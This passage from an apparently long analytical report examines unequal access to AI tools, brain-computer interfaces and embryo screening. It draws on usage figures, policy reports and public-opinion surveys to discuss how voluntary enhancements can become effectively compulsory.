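Microsoft's figures for the first quarter of 2026 also allow a comparison with older technologies.

| Share of people | North | South | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have electricity | 98.1% | 88.9% | 1.10 |
| Use the internet | 90.1% | 65.7% | 1.37 |
| Have basic digital skills | 70.1% | 48.2% | 1.45 |
| Use generative AI | 27.5% | 15.4% | 1.79 |

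The gap in access to electricity has nearly closed, the gap in internet use has partly closed, and digital skills lag behind both. Mobile phones spread through poor countries faster than computers did, partly because people who can't read can still make calls. Using the internet well also takes skill, which researchers have long distinguished from access. Two pupils may have the same phone and connection, but one may learn calculus while the other mostly watches videos.

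If people in the South were as likely to be online as people in the North, and the share of internet users who use AI stayed the same, AI use in the South would rise from 15.4% to about 21%, closing nearly half the gap. This estimate is rough, because people who are still offline tend to be poorer and might take up AI more slowly, and because Microsoft already uses internet access in its estimates. Even so, connecting everyone would probably leave a large gap.

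Experience with AI seems to matter as well. Anthropic found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. The difference was about 3 points among people doing the same kind of task, and about 4 after also adjusting for country, model and purpose. Claude judged whether each conversation succeeded. Many people who got nothing out of Claude will also have left within six months, which makes the longer-term users look better.

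If the difference does come from practice, a newcomer could close the gap in half a year. Anthropic worries that the benefits of starting early may compound. Four points is a small difference, but it was measured mostly in conversations with an assistant, and the difference could be larger when people have to direct agents through a week's work.

### Free models, paid agents and models kept back

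There are three levels of access to AI. Almost anyone with a phone and an internet connection can use a free chatbot. Agents that work for hours cost far more, so the amount of work a person can hand over depends on how much they can spend on computing. AI laboratories reserve their most capable models for their own staff or selected users. Microsoft's headline figures count people who only use free chatbots together with those who have greater access.

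A free chatbot provides much of what AI can offer an ordinary person. It can explain a tenancy agreement, draft a complaint or translate a doctor's letter. In the experiment in Argentina, less educated people who had help from a model that is now old scored higher than people with at least half a degree who worked without it.

The second layer divides people by money. Anthropic measured the computing used in work conversations in tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as many tokens as those from the worst-paid third. Building an app took at least fifteen times as many tokens as a typical explanation. There are large exceptions to the pattern. Pharmacists' tasks used a twentieth as many tokens as those of statistical assistants, though pharmacists earn about three times as much.

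People who use AI agents also tend to use stronger models. Opus, Anthropic's most capable class of model in that period, handled 54% of sessions with the company's programming agent and 10% of ordinary conversations. In the survey, the share of work done through that agent was about 6 percentage points lower for women than for men in similar occupations, so even people who all have accounts can differ in their use of agents and stronger models.

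Companies increasingly charge for agents by the amount of work they do. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that the number of customers paying for Microsoft's Copilot assistant this way grew by more than 75% in the quarter to September 2026. Suppose a law firm budgets $1,000 a month per lawyer for agents, and a solo lawyer pays $20. At the same price per token, the firm's lawyer can have agents do fifty times as much work. She won't get fifty times as much done, because she still has to decide what is worth doing and check some of it. But in a case with a million documents, she can have agents read all of them, which the solo lawyer can't afford.

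The bottom layer may gradually absorb the second as prices fall. An agent that costs $1,000 a month this year might cost $20 a month in three years, but by then the firm could be spending its $1,000 on something better. The lawyer working alone would have gained a lot in absolute terms but might be no closer to winning the case.

#### Whether the models kept back are the sharpest gap

Outsiders saw some of the third layer's results in the wave of mathematical proofs in 2026. OpenAI's 722 manuscripts came from a model it had not released, and the model that refuted the assumptions about computing speed was internal to Anthropic. A mathematician at an ordinary university could read the results, but she could not subscribe to either model to work on her own problems.

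How much this matters depends on how long companies keep new models to themselves. Suppose the longest job that the best model can handle doubles every six months, and a company releases each model six months after its staff start using it. Its staff can always give AI jobs twice as long as paying customers can, even though every model is eventually released. If the company waits a year, the jobs can be four times as long.

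Even a fourfold lead is small compared with the gap between having AI and having none. That gap, the bottom layer, matters most for the living standard of a farmer in Malawi. The third layer matters more for power. A company can use its best model to help build the next one, and the few people who direct that work can use an ability that governments, competitors and critics may not yet have. Davidson and colleagues' coup scenarios include this kind of exclusive access.

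The mathematics is only indirect evidence that the third layer is important, because OpenAI supplied the computing as well as the model. A public model with the same budget might have solved many of the same problems, in which case the barrier was money. Giving released models the same 4,000 problems and the same amount of computing would test this. It would also help to know how long companies use their models before release and how much of their computing they reserve for themselves, but outsiders have no regular figures for either. Unreleased models probably create the sharpest gap in power today, though that is a judgement from a handful of cases, and the gap is both worrying and hard to measure because companies keep these models secret.

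### Who has a brain implant

Neuralink runs some of the largest trials of implanted brain-computer interfaces. Other companies and universities run smaller ones, and the number of people worldwide with these implants is probably in the low hundreds at most. Far more people have older kinds of implant, such as stimulators for the tremor of Parkinson's disease, but those treat an illness and don't link the patient to a computer.

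*Towards an EU Neurotechnology Strategy*, a white paper from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, credits China with the first medical brain implant to go on sale. This presumably means the first implanted brain-computer interface, since brain stimulators have been on sale for decades. *Delivering Responsible Neurotechnologies Governance* (2026) describes such interfaces as "commercially viable medical interventions", which somewhat overstates the field's progress, since the leading American device is still investigational.

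A paralysed person with an implant can move a cursor, type and play games by trying to move. That can transform her life, but a healthy person can do all of it by hand, usually faster. The operation carries a risk of bleeding and infection, and the device may work less well over time. In Neuralink's first patient, many of the fine threads that picked up signals slipped out of place within weeks, and the company had to change its software to restore his control. If the company that made an implant closes, the patient may be left with a device in her head that nobody repairs or updates.

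Headsets and headbands need no surgery and already have a larger market than implants. The Centre for Future Generations found that companies selling to consumers have outnumbered medical ones since 2018 and now make up 56% to 60% of the industry. Many promise better focus, sleep or mood. The Open Knowledge Foundation's *8 recommendations to shape the future of our brain commons* (2026) found a significant gap between the marketing and what the products can do, and noted that many people believe the devices read minds.

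On 2 November 2026 RAND Europe, a policy research institute, and the Centre for Future Generations published *Governing Augmentative Brain-Computer Interfaces*. Nexithon Technologies' *The Rules for Brain Augmentation Arrived Before the Augmentation* (2026) summarises its main finding, which is that no interface on sale has shown robust augmentation beyond normal human ability under real-world conditions. People without one are therefore at no measurable disadvantage today.

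A headset that kept a tired pilot as alert as a rested one would fail RAND's test, because it would raise his ability on that flight without taking him beyond what people can normally do. Airlines might still favor pilots who wore one when assigning night routes, so devices could affect people's jobs well before any of them passed the test.

RAND and the Centre drew on nine interviews with researchers and company staff and a workshop that discussed seven scenarios. The experts expected the first real enhancement to be control of external devices, followed by decoding speech without surgery. They expected new senses to take longer, and thought better thinking would need a much deeper understanding of the brain. They gave no dates, which was sensible given how few experts took part and how limited the evidence was.

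### How a voluntary device becomes compulsory

No employer or army has to order anyone to wear a device. Suppose a mining company offers its drivers a headband that detects fatigue:

1. In the first year the headband is free and optional, and the company promises not to discipline anyone over the readings.
2. The insurer lowers the premium for shifts on which everybody wears one, so managers start asking why some drivers don't.
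3. Night shifts, which pay more, go to wearers, because the company can show that they were awake.
4. The company lengthens shifts from ten hours to twelve, since the headband will warn a driver who gets too tired.
5. A driver who still refuses now has a job that is dangerous without the device, and her manager has a genuine safety reason to move her to worse-paid work.

The fourth step does the most harm because the company has rearranged the work around people who have the device, although nobody has broken the original promise. This resembles Wikler's argument about enhanced majorities. According to Nexithon Technologies, companies are already trying out fatigue monitoring in mining and aviation, but the RAND report names no employer, school or military unit that uses an interface to enhance anybody.

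Refusal is harder in an army. A soldier who declines an implant might face no punishment, but her unit could train with tactics that rely on it and leave her behind when it deploys, which could hurt her career because promotion often depends on deployment. Her commander also controls her postings and leave, so an offer may feel like an order even when she is free to refuse. If she accepts, she can't return the implant when she leaves the army, as she could a headset.

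#### Rules for access and refusal

Few rules deal specifically with these devices, according to the OECD's *Brain‑computer interfaces and the governance system*. In 2025 UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, adopted a non-binding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. It urges governments to keep the technology affordable and warns against using it to monitor workers' productivity.

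RAND and the Centre would regulate each use of a device rather than the device, because the same headset might help a stroke patient recover or monitor an office worker. For each use, they ask which ability it affects, who benefits, who bears the risk, and whether a person can really refuse. They also want governments to protect the right to refuse, favor devices whose effects people can reverse, and hold makers responsible for as long as the device is in use.

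This approach suits the mining company's case well, because the headband passes every ordinary safety check but fails on the last of those questions. A right to refuse it would have to protect the driver's pay and her chance of a night shift as well as her job, and stop the company from designing the work so that only wearers could do it safely. A court can compare two pay slips fairly easily, but it would find it much harder to decide whether a twelve-hour shift was reasonable.

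From January 2027, California employers may not use AI-enabled workplace tools to collect neural data from their workers. Without those readings, a company has no basis for rewarding people who wear a monitoring headband. But the law makes exceptions for some defence and aerospace work and for safety, and fatigue in a mine is a safety matter. The exceptions roughly cover the jobs where workers are likely to face the most pressure to wear a device.

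The European Group on Ethics, which advises the European Commission, argued in September 2026 that rules about individuals' data are too narrow. Its statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI*, covers whole systems of devices, models and cloud services that could infer people's mental states and influence them in a continuous loop, though it acknowledges that many of these abilities are still unevenly developed. The argument has some force against relying on a right that each person exercises alone, because if ninety of a hundred drivers accept the headband, their data may set the pace of work for the other ten.

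Fair access and a right to refuse can also conflict. RAND and the Centre want governments to address equity before differences in access produce a two-tier workforce, and they note that anti-discrimination law does not yet distinguish between augmented and unaugmented people. The obvious remedy, offering a useful device free to everyone, would help workers who want one but can't afford it. But a worker who doesn't want one would lose her most convenient excuse, that she can't afford it, and her employer might then treat her refusal as a lack of commitment.

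Workers have no comparable protection against being made to use AI tools. An employer can generally require staff to use a chatbot, just as it can require them to use a spreadsheet, and few people would call that a violation of the mind. But an accountant who objects to AI on principle may lose her job over it next year, long before anyone offers her an implant.

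## What the public and experts expect

An accountant who refuses AI tools is safer from being left behind if most of her colleagues refuse them too. Surveys give some idea of how many people would take up an augmentation, but the same people can give very different answers when asked whether they approve of a technology, whether they want to use it, and what they think it will do to society.

### Testing embryos and choosing between them

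In August 2026 Edmond Awad and colleagues published a study of embryo screening in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They recruited 1,467 American adults, with quotas to match the national population, and asked them to imagine having fertility treatment. About half said whether they would test embryos for four attributes. The others saw genetic information about pairs of embryos and picked one from each pair. The table gives the results from the Uehiro Oxford Institute's press release, *People say they would not want to test embryos for traits* (2026).

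| Attribute | Would test for it | How much less often people picked an embryo with a raised risk |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 79% | 40 points |
| Low IQ | 65% | 32 points |
| Antisocial behaviour | 58% | 36 points |
| Vision impairment | 55% | 19 points |

Overall, 61% were willing to test for the two non-medical traits. A sample of 623 adults in China showed a similar pattern, with slightly larger differences between embryos.

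Awad interprets the results to mean that people are uneasy about asking for such information but act on it once they have it. The choices people made support the second claim better than their answers about testing support the first. More people would test for low IQ than for poor vision, so they were not simply accepting medical tests and rejecting the rest. One half of the sample answered the questions about testing and the other half made the choices, so the study can't show that anyone who would decline a test for IQ would use its result.

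The choices may still be the better guide to demand. A couple who pay a company to screen for heart disease may receive an IQ estimate in the same report, and on these figures many would use it. But the choices were hypothetical, and the scenarios presented every risk in the same clear format. The Uehiro Oxford Institute concedes that real predictions of cognitive ability within a family are far weaker than those in the scenarios.

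Survey wording also affects the results. Awad and colleagues asked about avoiding low IQ, whereas earlier surveys asked about selecting for high IQ. In one of the earlier surveys, of 1,435 Americans, 72% approved of embryo screening in general but only 30% to 36% approved of using it for traits, according to the review *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk*. Approval and willingness are different measures, so wording can't account for the whole difference. But a clinic that ranks embryos by predicted IQ is both avoiding low scores and selecting high ones, so it can advertise its service either way.

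Much of the approval is also weakly held. In *Public Attitudes, Interests, and Concerns Regarding Polygenic Embryo Screening*, Furrer, Barlevy and colleagues (2024) showed some people a list of concerns, such as unequal access and feeling pressured to use the technology, before asking for their opinion. Others saw the list afterwards. Medical Xpress (2024) reports that approval was 28 percentage points lower among people who saw the list first, while uncertainty was 24 points higher. So most of the lost approval became uncertainty, with very little becoming opposition.

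Someone can have concerns about embryo screening and still approve of it, as many of Furrer's respondents did. This helps explain a poll that seems to conflict with the others. The Ethics and Public Policy Center (2025), a conservative think tank that favours regulation, found with the pollster YouGov that four in five respondents had at least some concerns about embryo screening. The Federalist's *4 In 5 Americans Are ‘Concerned’ About Silicon Valley’s Unregulated Embryo-Screening Scheme* (2025) reports that the poll sampled 1,100 people aged 18 to 45.

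### Who would use it

In January 2022, Meyer, Tan and colleagues (2023) asked 6,823 Americans how likely they were to use embryo selection, gene editing or an SAT course if it raised their child's chance of attending a top-100 college from 3% to 5%. Each person considered one of the three, assuming that it was free and, for the genetic methods, that it was safe and they were already having IVF. The average likelihood was 43% for embryo selection, 34% for gene editing and 69% for the course.

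People with a degree were keener on embryo selection than people without one (48% against 40%). Meyer and colleagues warn that this could widen existing inequalities, as gains build up in the same families over generations. Having to pay for it would probably widen the difference further, since graduates tend to earn more.

Demand may be higher in parts of Asia. In *Singaporean attitudes to cognitive enhancement*, Haining, Toh and colleagues (2025) asked 1,438 adults nearly the same questions in October 2023. On average, respondents put their likelihood of using embryo selection at 57%, and 58% thought they were more likely than not to use it, compared with 38% of Americans. Singapore does not currently permit the practice. Better-off people were keener, as in the United States, but in Singapore the difference was by household income rather than education.

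Malay respondents in Singapore gave an average likelihood of 70%, compared with 57% for Chinese and 40% for Indian respondents. Haining and colleagues suggest that Malays, a minority who often lose out in competition for university places and jobs, may see selection as a way to improve their children's prospects. If so, some of the strongest demand would come from people who already feel left behind. The evidence is thin because the panel had too few Malays and needed weighting to correct for it.

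*Human cognitive enhancement and reprogenetic technologies in Malaysia* reports almost the opposite result from a survey of Muslim undergraduates. Only 20.5% agreed that embryo screening was acceptable, and about 55% disagreed. Most Malays in Singapore are Muslim too, so religion can't be the whole explanation. The Malaysian students were judging whether a practice was acceptable, not considering a free advantage for their own child as the Singaporeans were.

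### Predictions about pressure and inequality

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has asked the most detailed questions about society. It surveyed 10,260 US adults from 1 to 7 November 2021, using a panel recruited by random sampling of home addresses (*AI and Human Enhancement*, 2022). Some questions were about brain chips that would let people process information faster and more accurately (*Public cautious about enhancing cognitive function using computer chip implants*), and others were about editing embryos to cut a baby's risk of serious disease (*Americans are closely divided over editing a baby's genes*, 2022).

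| If use became widespread | Brain chips | Gene editing |
|---|---|---|
| Good idea for society | 13% | 30% |
| Bad idea for society | 56% | 30% |
| Would want it for themselves or their baby | 20% | 48% |
| Most people, or most parents, would feel pressure to get it | 60% | 73% |
| Gap between higher and lower incomes would grow | 57% | 55% |
| Gap would shrink | 10% | 8% |

These answers are now mainly of historical interest because Pew collected them before chatbots came into general use and before Neuralink had put an implant in anybody. The gene editing question was also about disease, so the 48% who wanted gene editing might not want it used to make their child more intelligent.

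Pew asked about incomes only in relative terms. Its closest question to living standards was about productivity at work, which 62% thought brain chips would increase. Pew did not ask whether people without chips would lose influence or legal protection.

The survey answers also don't make a wider gap more likely. Only 5% of respondents had heard a lot about brain chips for enhancement, and another 32% had heard a little. The effect on incomes would depend on how well the chips worked, what they cost and who owned the companies that used them, and people who have just heard of the idea can't know any of that. Their answers are much better evidence of whether they might buy a chip or vote to restrict them.

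Even that evidence can become outdated quickly. In a 1969 Harris poll, most Americans objected to IVF. In 1978, a month after the birth of the first IVF baby, over 60% supported it and would consider using it. Interest in brain chips has shown no such rise so far. Pew Research Center (2016) found that 32% of Americans would want one, more than in 2021, though the question was worded differently. In July 2024, after Neuralink's first operation, *Computer chip technology* (Simeon, 2024) reported that 20% of YouGov respondents in 17 markets would consider an implant (25% of men and 15% of women).

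Politicians could probably win support for strict safety tests. In Pew's 2021 survey, 83% wanted brain chips to meet a higher standard than other medical devices. Support for wider regulation would be harder to win, because about 64% of Democrats worried that government would not go far enough in regulating the chips, while 62% of Republicans worried that it would go too far.

### What invited experts predict

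Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center regularly invites technology executives, academics and writers to say what they expect from digital change. They choose whether to reply, so any percentages may not represent experts in general. The essays respondents write are more useful, because readers can judge an argument without knowing how many people share it.

The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Being Human in 2035* reports on a 2025 canvassing that asked whether dependence on AI would change "being human" for better or worse by 2035. Ray Schroeder, a retired university administrator, predicts that AI will make people less selfish by reminding them how their actions affect others. Jonathan Grudin expects inequality to keep rising if progress is gradual. He thinks that if AGI arrives and doesn't take over, the people who control it will prosper the most. Both predictions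 are guesses, but Grudin identifies who would gain and why.

The 2026 canvassing, on human resilience, asked how people might "embrace, resist and/or struggle with" transformative change. Because the question presupposed such change, it probably drew fewer replies from people who expect little to happen. More than 200 people sent essays, including R. Ray Wang, the founder of a technology research firm. Wang (2026) predicts that augmented people will compete with "natural" humans, and that the rich will get smarter and stronger through "mods" while other classes fall behind. He then asserts, without argument, that "We have the right to be purely human without mods."

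Wang's slogan could mean either of two rights. The first is a right not to have a device forced on you. It would demand little of other people, but the surgeon who declines an implant could have this right and still lose her patients. The second is a right to make a decent living without mods. It would protect her much better, but somebody would have to pay for it, perhaps through taxes on augmented people. Wang's prediction about competition is a reason to want the second right, though the first would be easier to get into law.

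Mauro Rios, a co-founder of Uruguay's Electronic Government Agency, describes the same difficulty for whole countries. He expects some countries to reject AI, but he thinks many of them will adopt it to some extent against their wishes, because they could not otherwise take a full part in world affairs.

### Opposing a practice and adopting it anyway

The college example in Meyer and colleagues' survey shows why a person might do this too. About 3% of students get a place at a top 100 college. Suppose the number of places is fixed, and a selected child is always five thirds as likely to get one as an unselected child, as in the survey (5% against 3%). A child's chances then depend on how many other parents select.

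| Parents who select | Selected child's chance | Unselected child's chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3% |
| 10% | 4.7% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 3.1% | 1.9% |
| All | 3% | – |

When 10% of parents use selection, a mother who dislikes it can abstain fairly comfortably, because her child's chance falls by only 0.2 percentage points. When 90% use it, her child loses more than a third of the original chance if she abstains, so she may give in. Once all parents select, every child's chance is back at 3%, as with Bognar's couples who both pay for height. She could vote for a ban and still use selection if the ban failed, without being inconsistent.

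Surveys have not yet shown how many people want gene editing for their own baby but think it would be bad for society. In Pew's survey, 48% wanted it for their own baby and 30% called it good for society, so at least 18% wanted it without calling it good. But 39% were unsure about its effect on society, and all of that 18% could have been unsure rather than opposed.

Meyer and colleagues came closer by telling some people that nine in ten parents used the service and others that one in ten did. Willingness to use embryo selection was 5 percentage points higher in the first group. If that effect held in real life, sixteen more users would persuade only one more person, which is far too weak an effect to lead everyone to use it. But respondents read only a brief statement about other people, and the survey described the same rise from 3% to 5% to both groups. It left out the penalty for abstaining,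 which changes the mother's mind in the example. Meyer and colleagues note that someone might want less inequality and still choose a technology that adds to it, and that they did not study this.

A better survey could start with two questions from *Why (not) use AI?* (2025), which asked respondents whether a technology should exist and whether they would use it if it did. People who answer no and then yes may fear falling behind others who use it, or they may just be curious. To tell the difference, researchers could randomly vary the share of other parents said to use embryo selection, state what would happen to an unselected child in each case, and ask respondents whether they would select and whether they would support a ban that applied to everyone. If people supported the ban at every level of use but were much more willing to select when told that 90% of parents did so than when told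 that 10% did, competition would be the likely reason.

Experiments with money can test whether people mean what they say. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, ran such experiments with college students who used TikTok and Instagram. The platforms seemed to benefit users when the calculation assumed everyone else's use stayed the same. The estimated benefit became negative once it included the harm to people who stayed off. Some active users also preferred a world without the platform. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, call this a "product market trap".

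Nobody can pay parents to undo the choice of an embryo, but a university could run a similar experiment with AI tools. It could ask students how much they would need to be paid to give up AI for a term, first if they did it alone and then if everyone on their course did it too. If the answers were $300 and $20, most of AI's value to those students would come from not falling behind each other. Nurses might ask for a lot in both cases, because if AI helps them catch mistakes, their patients would be worse off when every nurse stopped using it.
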